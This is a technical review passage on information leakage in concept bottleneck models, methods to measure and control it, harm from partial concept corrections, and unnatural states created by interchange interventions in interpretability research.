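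Leakage was greater when a needed concept was missing. Mahinpei and colleagues made a label that was true when at least two of three independent yes-or-no concepts were true, then left the third concept out of the bottleneck. The two remaining concepts determine the label only when they agree, which is half the time. Guessing the rest gives at most 75% accuracy, but jointly trained bottlenecks with a small λ scored over 90%. Adding a spare, unlabelled value to the bottleneck didn't solve the problem, because that value did not reliably learn the missing concept. Removing correlations between concept representations didn't solve it either, since two uncorrelated quantities can still reveal a lot about each other.

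### What causes leakage

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace these results to the training objective. The concept loss only requires that a value be enough to recover its concept. The value can also contain other information without penalty, and in the worst case it could encode the entire image.

They also found extra information that didn't help predict the label. On images of coloured shapes, they trained a bottleneck to name the shape, then tried to predict the object's orientation from the concept values. Even after they accounted for the true concepts, these values removed about 21% of the uncertainty about orientation.

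Parisini and colleagues found more leakage when λ was small. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it in the jointly trained models, and when λ was above about 10, some models failed to learn the label or began to leak more again. Leakage was also higher when the concept values were unbounded raw scores than when they were probabilities, because raw scores can carry more additional information. Removing concepts that the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

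The last condition is a predictor too simple for the task, which increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons. Many designers use a predictor that only adds up weighted concept values, because people can read the weights. If the true rule is more complicated, the encoder can compensate by distorting the concept values, which may make them harder to interpret.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini and colleagues turn their two definitions into scores. For task leakage in concept i, the score is

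CTLᵢ = max( 0, [ I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y) ] / H(y) ),

where H is entropy, the uncertainty in a quantity, measured in bits. For leakage between concepts i and j, it is

ICLᵢⱼ = max( 0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) / √(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)) ).

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together and ask how much the network's values reveal about the label once the true concepts are known:

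I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

Leakage is the information about the label that a network's concept values carry beyond the true concepts. One way to estimate it is to train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true concepts plus the network's values. The estimated leakage is how much the second classifier improves on the first.

These measures can disagree completely. In the four-species example, the true concepts already determine the species, so H(y | c) and therefore Makonnen and colleagues' measure are zero, even though the predictor ignores the beak. For the opposite case, suppose the label is the bird's sex, which neither wing colour nor beak shape reveals. Each concept value comes in a slightly higher and a slightly lower version, and the bird is male when both are high or both are low. Neither value alone reveals the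 sex or the other value, so Parisini and colleagues' scores are zero, even though the two values together reveal the sex completely. The table gives the exact results for equally common species and equally common sexes.

| Made-up network | CTL | ICL | I(y; ĉ given c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, with A and B at 0.90 and 0.95 | 1 | none (one concept) | 1 bit |
| Wing-colour value reveals all four species | 0.5 for wing colour | 0.71 | 0 |
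| Two values together reveal the sex | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

Because CTL is a difference, it can also miss leakage. If an encoder's mistakes about wing colour remove as much information about the species as leakage adds, the score is zero.

Tests of these measures are encouraging but limited. CTL correlated with how much accuracy bottlenecks lost when given all the true concepts, with coefficients ranging from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. Makonnen and colleagues worked almost entirely with synthetic data in which they controlled the leakage. Their estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage, but it was sometimes negative, which is impossible for the true quantity.

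Like a probe, all these scores measure what the concept values contain, not what the predictor uses. Correcting the concept values tests the predictor directly, but it only partly reveals whether the predictor uses leaked information. Parisini and colleagues treat a fall in accuracy after true corrections as a sign of leakage, but warn that a rise does not rule out leakage.

### Rounding the concept values

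One remedy is to round each concept value to 0 or 1 before the predictor receives it, and to train the predictor on true concepts. The one-concept bird network would then have to guess between A and B. In an experiment like the one with odd and even digits, *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) reports 67.3% accuracy with probabilities and 50.5% with rounded values.

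Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep some of it by running the encoder many times with random neurons switched off, rounding each result, and giving the predictor the share of runs that came out as "present". Accuracy on the digits stayed at chance. On another dataset, where the concept was unclear only for examples with one of the two labels, accuracy rose from 51.9% with plain rounding to 95.2%. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a proper use of uncertainty, but it would count as leakage under Makonnen and colleagues' formula, because the share of runs contains information about the label that the true concept does not. Whether the method removes leakage therefore depends on whether a concept value is meant to represent the concept or the encoder's confidence in it.

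Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) kept rounded concepts and tried to regain the lost accuracy. According to Makonnen and colleagues, the 2022 model has a residual channel that bypasses the concepts. It also predicts the concepts in sequence, so that it can learn correlations between them and a correction to one can update the rest. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) notes that the residual channel improves performance but reduces interpretability and intervenability.

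Almudévar and colleagues later tested the sequential design without a residual channel. On the coloured shapes, the named concepts were the object's colour and size, and the task was to name its shape from four possibilities. The plain bottleneck was right 100% of the time and the sequential model 29.7%, compared with 25% for guessing. Nearly all of the plain bottleneck's success must have come from information other than colour and size.

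Rounding guarantees that the predictor receives only yes-or-no values, but a long list of them can still identify an image. Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by dividing the space of digit images at random. The yes-or-no values of 100 such concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 78.3% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for a single concept. This isn't leakage under Parisini and colleagues' definition, because the true values of the random concepts carry the same information. But it means that a predictor with 112 bird attributes could rely on combinations that have little to do with what the attributes mean. Rounding also doesn't change how the encoder produces its values, so an encoder that predicts black wings whenever it detects rocks would still do so.

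Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow some leakage but make it visible. Their predictor is a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that sorts examples into groups. They build a tree using only true concepts, then check whether unrounded values of the concepts already used can divide each final group further. In the one-concept example, the first tree leaves A and B in one group, and the question "is the value above 0.925?" separates them, for a gain of one bit. That question appears in the tree, where a user can see that it isn't about wing colour. This method gives better evidence than a leakage score because it shows which predictions use the extra information. However, it works only when the predictor is a tree, and it doesn't show what the extra information is.

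### Penalising extra information

Other researchers keep graded values and train the encoder to leave out whatever doesn't belong to the concept. Almudévar and colleagues penalise I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), the information that the value Zⱼ carries about the image X once the true concept Cⱼ is known. In practice, for a yes-or-no concept, they penalise the squared distance between the score and a target, which is 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent". They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the scores. The probabilities 0.90 and 0.95 correspond to raw scores of about 2.2 and 2.9. The penalty would pull both towards 3, and the noise would make any remaining gap hard for the predictor to use.

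To test this, they measured how much the values revealed about features that the named concepts leave out, as a share of the total uncertainty about those features. For the coloured shapes, the features were floor and wall colour. For CIFAR-10, a set of everyday photographs, the features were attributes they had held back from the concept list.

| Model | Extra information, shapes | Label accuracy, shapes | Extra information, photographs | Label accuracy, photographs |
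|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% |
| Sequential, rounded | 18.4% | 29.7% | 18.2% | 68.9% |
| Weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% |
| Medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% |
| Strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% |

A single measure can be misleading. The weak penalty removed most of the measured information about the floor and walls, yet the network still named every shape correctly from values that were supposed to hold only colour and size. Those values must also have carried information about the shape, which the measure did not cover. With the strong penalty, accuracy fell to about the level of the rounded model, which is good evidence that the predictor had little left to use except the named concepts. On the photographs, even the strong penalty barely changed the measured information, and Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge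 that complete removal remains difficult on such varied data.

The sequential model scores badly on extra information because Almudévar and colleagues measured its values before rounding. The predictor never receives these unrounded values, so the bad score does not mean that it uses them.

Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, penalise all the information that the concept values carry about the image, whether or not it concerns the concept. On the 200-species bird data, the penalty raised the accuracy of a jointly trained bottleneck from 70.8% to about 72.7%. With the penalty, accuracy also rose steadily as they corrected more groups of concepts, whereas without it accuracy dipped partway through.

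Galliamov and colleagues also report less leakage, using a score based on how well each concept's value predicts the other concepts. The penalty cut this score from 4.69 to about 2.0. But an independently trained bottleneck with rounded values scored 3.77, so by this measure the penalised network, which used probabilities, leaked less than one whose predictor received only yes-or-no answers. Parisini and colleagues had already found that the score is above zero even for rounded models and varies a lot when researchers repeat the measurement. Galliamov and colleagues also found that plain bottlenecks sometimes kept less information about the image than penalised ones. The penalty seems to make corrections work better, but these results don't establish that it does so by removing leakage.

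### Leakage that training on corrections can create

The vectors in concept embedding models can carry more leaked information than the single values in a plain bottleneck. Parisini and colleagues cite earlier results in which these models classified birds about as well after researchers removed up to 90% of the named concepts.

They also found that training on corrections can add another form of leakage. A true correction always selects the vector, "present" or "absent", that matches the image. Training can therefore reduce the loss by putting information about the label in the matching vector and leaving it out of the other. Suppose the model is given a photograph of species A and cannot determine whether the wings are black. Its "black wings" vector might encode that the bird is an A, while its "not black" vector contains nothing useful. When a birdwatcher enters "black", the model gets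 the species right. The model appears to have used the wing colour, but the species information came from the photograph, and the correction only selected the vector that contained it.

Parisini and colleagues call this alignment leakage, and they measured it by comparing how well the matching and non-matching vectors predict the label. It appeared on the bird data and one synthetic dataset but not on the other three datasets. It was stronger when training included more corrections and gave more weight to the concepts. Where leakage occurs, a strong response to corrections is partly due to it, so intervenability can't show that such a model reasons by its concepts. Someone who only wants corrections to help may not mind the leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga defends extra information on similar grounds, although that information may become unreliable when new images differ from those used in training.

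## Whether extra information can be harmless under correction

Removing all the extra information from concept values can make a model much less accurate, so some researchers would rather keep it and control what happens when someone corrects a concept. In June 2026, Espinosa Zarlenga argued that this extra information, called leakage, can be harmless under correction and proposed conditions under which it would be. In October, a paper that Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote proved that meeting those conditions almost perfectly does not prevent harm.

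### Why some leakage may be necessary

Suppose the designers of the bird network include wing colour as a concept but forget beak shape. A strict bottleneck can then tell species A and B from C and D, but it can't distinguish the two species within each pair. A better detector of wing colour wouldn't help. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets like this are normal outside benchmarks, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a task will need. For a model with an incomplete set to be accurate, its predictor has to receive information that the true concepts don't contain.

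A hybrid concept model explicitly gives its predictor information beyond the concept values, through a set of unlabelled activations called the residual, which training can use for anything. A correction overwrites a concept value and usually leaves the residual unchanged.

Language models with concept layers seem to need a residual too. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that splits its final activations into known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, the model scored about 0.31 without the residual and 0.36 with it.

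Strict bottlenecks lose accuracy when they predict concepts wrongly, as well as when concepts are missing. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) used a version of the 200-species bird data that kept only 22 of the 112 concepts. A bottleneck with rounded values named 47.9% of the birds correctly, but a simple classifier given the true values of the same 22 concepts reached 84.9%. Most of the bottleneck's errors therefore came from wrongly predicted concepts. Better concept detection might recover some of that accuracy without leakage, but not all of it, because the true labels describe the species and can include features hidden in a particular photograph.

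Missing concepts mattered more on animal photographs, where the models used nine of the 85 concepts. The rounded bottleneck scored 68.2%, the classifier given the true concept values scored 76.2%, and a model with a residual scored about 92%.

### Two conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when it meets two conditions. Let Y be the label, X the image, Cᵢ the true value of concept i, and C the true values of all concepts. Let C̄ᵢ be the part of the network's representation that a correction to concept i overwrites, and R the part that it does not change.

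- **Sufficiency** means that the residual supplies whatever the true concepts leave out: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C).
- **Localization** means that what a concept reveals about the label is found in the part that a correction overwrites: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | R, the other concept values) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | the other true concepts).

In the bird network with only wing colour named, the true wing colour leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the residual holds the beak shape, it supplies that bit, so sufficiency holds. The wing-colour value then supplies the other bit, so localization holds too.

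But if the residual contains the species itself, sufficiency still holds because the residual includes the missing bit. The wing-colour value then adds nothing to what the residual already contains, so localization fails. The predictor can ignore that value, and correcting it may not change the prediction.

The conditions describe only what the representations contain, so a predictor can still use those representations badly. Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledges this and treats benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and responsive to corrections.

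### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which we can call the full-intervention loss:

L_int = E[ ℓ( f(c, R(x)), y ) ].

For each training image x, the network computes its residual R(x) as usual. Training then replaces all the concept values with the true ones, c, and penalises the predictor f if it gets the label y wrong. This penalty, L_int, is added to the ordinary task and concept losses. In a model with no residual, L_int is the loss that trains the predictor of an independent bottleneck. It requires only one more run of the predictor per example, and it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

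The proof that this loss encourages sufficiency is short. With cross-entropy and a flexible enough predictor, the lowest loss possible for a given encoder is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the true concepts and the residual are known:

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C).

The data determine the first term on the right, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second, which is the information about the label that the residual adds to what the true concepts provide.

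The proof does not establish localization, because a residual that holds the species also brings L_int to zero, even if the predictor ignores every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga expects training to avoid this solution because neural networks tend to learn simpler solutions first. When the true wing colour is already available at a known place, the network has less to learn if it reads the colour there and uses the residual only for the beak. This argument is plausible when the missing information is simple, but less convincing when recognising the whole species is as easy as recognising the missing feature.

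A large residual can also memorise training images. To discourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga switched off 75% of the residual activations at random when training on a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each.

### Results with 22 bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment used 22 bird concepts and a hybrid model with 500 residual activations. Corrections hardly affected this model's answers without L_int, but with it, accuracy rose as more concepts were corrected. Before any corrections, the hybrid model's accuracy was 73.31%, compared with 47.61% for an independent bottleneck.

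The hybrid model also predicted the concepts about as well as the bottleneck did, with a mean ROC-AUC of 93.65% compared with 93.90%. For one concept, ROC-AUC is the chance that the network scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%.

The loss had a similar effect in other hybrid and embedding models, and on four more datasets. Plain bottlenecks, which have no separate residual, did worse on the animal photographs with nine concepts. When trained jointly with L_int, they were more accurate than an independent bottleneck without interventions, but the first corrections lowered their accuracy because each one overwrote leaked information along with the concept.

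Espinosa Zarlenga then asked whether the hybrid model used concepts in the same way as the independent bottleneck. Both had linear predictors, which add up weighted inputs. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. Two independent bottlenecks trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid model trained without L_int shared only 2.01 with an independent bottleneck.

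This is good evidence that the loss makes the predictor rely on the named concepts, since the hybrid model could have relied on any of its 522 inputs. But it doesn't show that the residual matters little. If five concepts each have a weight of 2 and 500 residual activations each have a weight of 0.1, the five largest weights all belong to concepts, yet the residual activations together can contribute five times as much. The accuracy figures suggest that the residual matters, because the hybrid model must have been right on at least a quarter of the test photographs that the independent bottleneck got wrong.

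*[sic]*

That quarter is a share of all the test photographs, not only of the bottleneck's errors: the two accuracies differ by 25.7 percentage points.

A more direct test is to disable the residual. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) replaces it with a value that doesn't depend on the image and counts how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, in some cases even when the concepts were enough for the task. Debot and Marra point out that a model can respond strongly to corrections and still carry much of the label information in its residual. The comparison of weights doesn't rule this out for the hybrid model.

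### A network trained without a concept loss

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with L_int but no concept loss, assigning one neuron in the second-to-last layer to each of the 22 concepts. During training, L_int overwrote these neurons with the true concept values, but nothing directly rewarded the network for producing those values itself. The predictor also received the outputs of many other neurons, so the 22 did not form a bottleneck.

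Correcting the 22 neurons still improved the network's accuracy. The neurons also tracked their assigned concepts on ordinary photographs, with a mean ROC-AUC of 80.79%.

On one reading, training on interventions created the intended structure. The predictor uses the same weights whether a neuron's value comes from a person or from the network. Once the predictor has learned that a high value at the "black wings" neuron favours species A, the network can lower its ordinary task loss by raising that value on photographs of A. L_int can't directly train the weights leading into the neuron, because the intervention overwrites the neuron's value. The neurons came to track the concepts anyway, which suggests that the network uses them to some extent when nobody intervenes.

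On the other reading, training mainly taught the predictor to follow values that someone writes in, and the network uses the values it computes itself less strictly as measures of the concepts. The neurons tracked the concepts much less well than the hybrid model's concept values did. ROC-AUC also measures only the order of the values. A neuron that outputs 0.41 whenever the wings are black and 0.40 whenever they aren't scores 100%, although someone correcting it would write 1 or 0.

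An earlier experiment supports this second reading. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, trained a concept embedding model with a similar loss and varied the weight on the concept loss. The model responded strongly to corrections at every weight, including zero, but it predicted the concepts less accurately when the weight was low. A strong response to corrections therefore doesn't require the network's own values to be accurate.

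The 80.79% score is also hard to interpret because, with these bird labels, the network could recognise species A first and raise the "black wings" neuron as a result. The score shows that training created some of the intended correspondence, but not that the network uses it to identify the species. Setting the 22 neurons to their average values on ordinary photographs would help show how much the network relies on them.

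IIT connects a site to the network's own values more closely than L_int does. A swap in IIT can succeed only if the value the network computed for the source carries the right information. L_int writes in the correct answer, which works even if the network would never have produced it.

### How a true correction can do harm

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, with Espinosa Zarlenga as a co-author, tested whether the two conditions make corrections safe. They define intervention harm as the rise in average loss when someone sets a group of concepts S to their true values and the residual stays fixed:

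harm(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss with no corrections.

A negative value means the corrections helped. Endpoint harm is the harm from correcting every concept, and partial harm is from correcting only some.

They prove that harm can be arbitrarily large even if localization holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount. They do this with a small example, which we can describe with birds. Let C be 1 for black wings and 0 for brown, and let U be 1 for a long beak and 0 for a short one. All four combinations are equally common. Only C is a named concept, and the network has to predict Y = C + 10U.

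The network's wing detector is wrong 1% of the time. The residual is 1 if the detected wing value differs from the beak-shape value, and 0 if they are the same. The predictor recovers the beak-shape value by comparing the residual with the wing value, then calculates Y.

Suppose a bird has black wings and a long beak, so that Y is 11, but the detector reports brown wings:

| | Before the correction | After the correction |
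|---|---|---|
| Wing value | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Residual | 1 | 1 |
| Beak value recovered | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| Prediction | 10 | 1 |
| Squared error | 1 | 100 |

The correction fixes the wing value but makes the predictor use the residual incorrectly, since the network had computed the residual from the detector's mistake. The average squared error over all birds rises from 0.01 to 1.

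Localization holds exactly, because the true wing colour gives one bit of information about Y, and so does the detected wing value once the residual is known. Sufficiency nearly holds, because the residual gives about 0.92 of the one bit that the true wing colour leaves out. A more accurate detector would bring that figure closer to a full bit, and replacing the 10 with a large enough number would make the harm as large as we like.

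The theorem settles the question about the two conditions, but how much it matters in practice depends on how people measure harm. The network gives exactly the right number for 99% of birds both before and after corrections, so its accuracy doesn't change, but its wrong answers become much further off. L_int would also penalise this network heavily, because wing colour is its only concept and that loss trains on corrections to it. Verghese and colleagues used experiments to find out whether L_int makes corrections safe in a network with many concepts.

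### Correcting some concepts but not others

A bird network with 50 concepts has 2⁵⁰, or about a quadrillion, possible combinations of corrected and uncorrected concepts. The ordinary training loss covers the case where nobody corrects anything, and L_int covers the case where someone corrects everything. People will usually correct a few concepts, and neither loss covers that case.

Verghese and colleagues chose 80 sets of 50 concepts from the 312 in the bird data, some much less complete than others. For each set they trained three hybrid models with 32 residual activations: one with no intervention loss, one with L_int, and one with L_int and a new loss described below. They then corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders and measured the average loss on test photographs after each correction.

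Without an intervention loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, while with the intervention loss L_int, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019. But in 91.2% of the correction orders, the model did worse at some point along the way than with no corrections.

These harms were common but small. Verghese and colleagues counted any rise in average loss above 0.00000001 as a harm. With L_int, the worst harm from partial correction averaged 0.0054, equivalent to lowering the probability given to the right species from 50% to 49.7%. The benefit of correcting everything was even smaller, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 50.1%. Individual photographs may have changed much more, since gains on some can cancel losses on others in the average.

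Corrections helped far more in the experiments with 22 concepts. One likely reason is that those experiments used species-wide labels, which made each true value a reliable clue to the species. Verghese and colleagues used noisier labels, specific to each photograph. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that L_int leaves partial corrections unprotected than that such corrections do serious damage.

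Harm was greater when the concept set left more of the label unexplained, which is also when the case for leakage is strongest. Verghese and colleagues found the same pattern in computer-generated data with five named concepts, where they could check all 32 combinations and all 120 orders. More orders passed through a harmful state when the label depended more on unnamed concepts.

Training on full corrections thus left partial corrections unsafe, although the two differ only in how many concepts someone corrects. Standard IIT has the opposite gap, since it doesn't train on swaps of several variables at once.

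### Letting the residual change

In the example with the wings and the beak, the harm arises because the residual stays fixed when the wing value changes. Marcou and colleagues built a model that updates the residual as well. For each image, the model predicts how its concept scores and residual scores vary together, and it uses this to adjust the residual after a correction. With one concept and one residual activation, the rule is

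change in residual = (covariance / variance of the concept score) × change in concept score.

If the covariance is 1, the variance is 2 and a correction raises the concept score by 3, the residual score rises by 1.5.

On the birds with 22 concepts, this model's accuracy was 68.2% without corrections and more than 90% with all of them. But the update alone did not make corrections effective. When Marcou and colleagues increased the residual from 20 activations to 500 and trained without L_int, corrections hardly changed the model's accuracy. With L_int, the larger model responded to corrections about as well as the smaller one.

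Marcou and colleagues note that the residual will barely move if the model predicts that it covaries little with the concepts. They also corrected increasing numbers of randomly chosen concepts and measured average accuracy, which can rise steadily even if some orders of correction do harm.

### Penalising each harmful correction

Verghese and colleagues address partial harm with the monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes a prediction worse:

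L_mono = E[ max( 0, ℓ(S and i) − ℓ(S) ) ].

Here ℓ(S) is the loss on an example after correcting the concepts in S, and ℓ(S and i) is the loss after also correcting concept i. If the extra correction raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.45, the penalty is 0.05. If it lowers the loss, the penalty is zero. Training randomly samples the size of S, the concepts in it, and the concept i to correct next.

The network could reduce this penalty by changing its concept predictions to suit the predictor, which would make them less accurate. Verghese and colleagues prevent this by using the penalty to train only the residual and the predictor.

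Adding L_mono to L_int cut the share of correction orders in the bird data that included a harmful state from 91.2% to 51.4%. The average worst partial harm fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78% in all three kinds of model. In the computer-generated data, L_mono reduced harm at the endpoint less than L_int did, so the two losses work best together.

About half the correction orders still passed through a harmful state, even though L_mono trains directly on partial corrections. The remaining harms were tiny on average and may not matter for many uses. But Verghese and colleagues trained and tested with random orders, whereas a radiologist might start with the findings that look most doubtful or matter most to the diagnosis. They list this mismatch as a limitation. Every correction in their experiments supplied the recorded true value, so the results don't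 show how the model would respond to a radiologist's mistakes.

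## Swapped states that no ordinary input produces

Correcting a concept can give the predictor a combination of values that no photograph would produce. Swaps inside a network very often create such combinations too. Before training, the two hidden units of the AND network take only four pairs of values on ordinary inputs: (0.50, 0.55), (0.45, 0.05), (0.05, 0.50) and (0, 0). Swapping the first unit from the source (1, 0) into the base (1, 1) gives (0.45, 0.55), which is not one of the four. Each unit takes a different value on each input, so all 24 swaps between different inputs produce a pair outside the four.

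If the network handles (0.45, 0.55) with the computation it uses on ordinary inputs, its answer is evidence about that computation. But if the swap triggers a computation that ordinary inputs never trigger, the network can give the right answer for a reason unrelated to how it processes ordinary inputs.

### How far swapped states stray

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a state divergent when it lies outside the range of states that natural inputs produce. They use geometry to show how swapping coordinates between two natural states can create a divergent one. Suppose the natural states of one class fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the rightmost point, (1, 0), and the second from the topmost point, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.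 They prove that such swaps are guaranteed to produce natural states only if the natural states include every combination of the coordinates' values.

The AND network would meet this condition if each unit depended only on its own input. The four natural states would then be the corners of a rectangle, and every swap would land on a corner. The stray weights of 0.05 prevent this, so divergence here is a symptom of sites that hold something they shouldn't. Divergence can also occur when each site holds exactly what it should. For example, if the birds with the darkest wings also have the longest beaks, a swap can pair very dark wings with a short beak.

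Grant and colleagues then measured divergence in language models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the least average distance by which one would have to move one cloud of points to turn it into another. As a baseline, they compared natural states with other natural states. Three common methods exceeded the baseline:

- adding the average difference between two kinds of input to the activations
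- replacing activations with their reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into separate features
- swapping along directions found by distributed alignment search, the usual method for fitting a linear alignment map to a finished network

They say that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. It shows only that the states are unusual.

### When divergence does no harm

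Some unusual states make no difference to later layers. In the AND network before training, both output weights are 1, so raising one unit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged. Grant and colleagues count any change that doesn't affect later computation as harmless to claims about that computation as a whole.

In their other harmless case, only the sign of a value matters. Suppose the rest of the bird network depends on the wing-colour site only through whether its value is above zero, and that this value is usually higher when the beak is long. A swap can pair a long beak with an unusually low positive value. No photograph produces that pair, but the network treats it like any other black-winged, long-beaked bird.

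Whether a divergence is harmless depends on the claim being made. A change that doesn't affect the output because the effects of individual weights cancel out could still mislead someone studying those weights.

### Hidden pathways

Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They built a small example with three units, each of which outputs zero when its total input is negative. The network answers A if the units' sum is positive and B otherwise. Each class has two natural states. The intervention should turn each B state into an A by adding the average difference between the A states and the B states.

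| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the intervention | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions succeed, so a researcher who looked only at the answers would score them 100%. But the first B becomes an A entirely through unit 3, which is zero for every natural A.

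A hidden pathway can also have effects that the tests miss. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, and a context value that pushes the network towards it. Natural states never lead to C while the context value is below 1. The first altered B gives A, as intended, when the context value is below 0.75, but C when it is above 0.75. If every test uses a context value below 0.75, the intervention looks perfect. They call this a dormant behavioural change and point out that ruling it out would require testing every context.

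### The dispute over dormant directions

Two years earlier, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) raised the same concern about swaps along a single direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. Their toy network takes a number x, computes the hidden values (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. They call h₁ disconnected because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and h₂ dormant because it would affect the output but is always zero. The input therefore affects the output only through h₃.

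Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, with hidden states (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ moves the base state along that direction until it is as far along as the source state. This adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂, so the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the source's output, even though h₃ still holds the base's value. The swap activates h₂ because the two original states differ in h₁.

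Makelov and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, a language model, on the task of naming which of two people in a sentence receives something. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little to this task, but they trained a direction in that MLP to make the model act as though the two names had appeared in the opposite order. Swapping along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name, whereas swapping the whole MLP strengthened the preference by 8%. When they kept only the part of the direction that passes through the later weights, the effect fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream removed 140.7% of the preference, enough to reverse it, and still removed 127.5% after the same reduction.

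Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations will usually vary partly in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can also have a disconnected part. In the toy network, they find that removing the disconnected part of h₃, the unit that carries the signal, makes the swap give 1.8 instead of 5, so this test would label even h₃ an illusion.

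Their figure depends on not rescaling the shortened direction to length 1. With rescaling, the swap gives 5 again, but so does the same test on the misleading direction. The toy network has a single output, so both directions reduce to the same one once the disconnected part is removed. The test therefore can't separate them in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels are artificial here, since rotating the hidden layer makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. But they argue that in a real transformer, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, like an MLP and the residual stream.

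No input produces the state (3, 2, 1), since every natural state has the form (x, 0, x). This contradicts Wu and colleagues' further claim that interchange interventions stay within the states that inputs can produce. Swapping h₃ alone also gives an unnatural state, (1, 0, 5), but it is harmless because the output ignores h₁. The difference is that swapping along the misleading direction makes h₂ affect the output, which it never does on an ordinary input.

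Their objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The direction in the MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this job, so a consistent shift of nearly half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. That is a fair argument about the size of the effect, but it doesn't show that high interchange intervention accuracy often comes from dormant directions.

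One clue that a swapped state is unlike any an ordinary input produces is that swapping part of the state has a larger effect than swapping all of it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a state add up to approximately the effect of swapping the whole state. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In a small language model judging film reviews, swapping along a learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review did. Most of these excesses disappeared when they trained directions to match the effect of the whole swap instead of rewarding larger effects. IIT with cross-entropy also rewards larger effects, so comparing partial swaps with whole swaps would be useful there too.

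### Keeping swapped states close to natural ones

Grant and colleagues' remedy is the counterfactual latent loss, which pulls each swapped state towards a natural one. If a swap is supposed to produce brown wings and a long beak, they take natural inputs that have both, average their states to get a target t, and compare the swapped state h with it:

L_CL = ½‖h − t‖² − ½ cos(h, t).

The first term is half the squared distance between the states, and the second decreases as their directions align. Grant and colleagues add this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual loss for distributed alignment search.

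In the seven-billion-parameter model, a small weight on the new loss reduced divergence without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. The existing data contained few natural examples with the required combination of values, so one had to be generated for each swap. This could be a serious obstacle when some combinations rarely or never occur.

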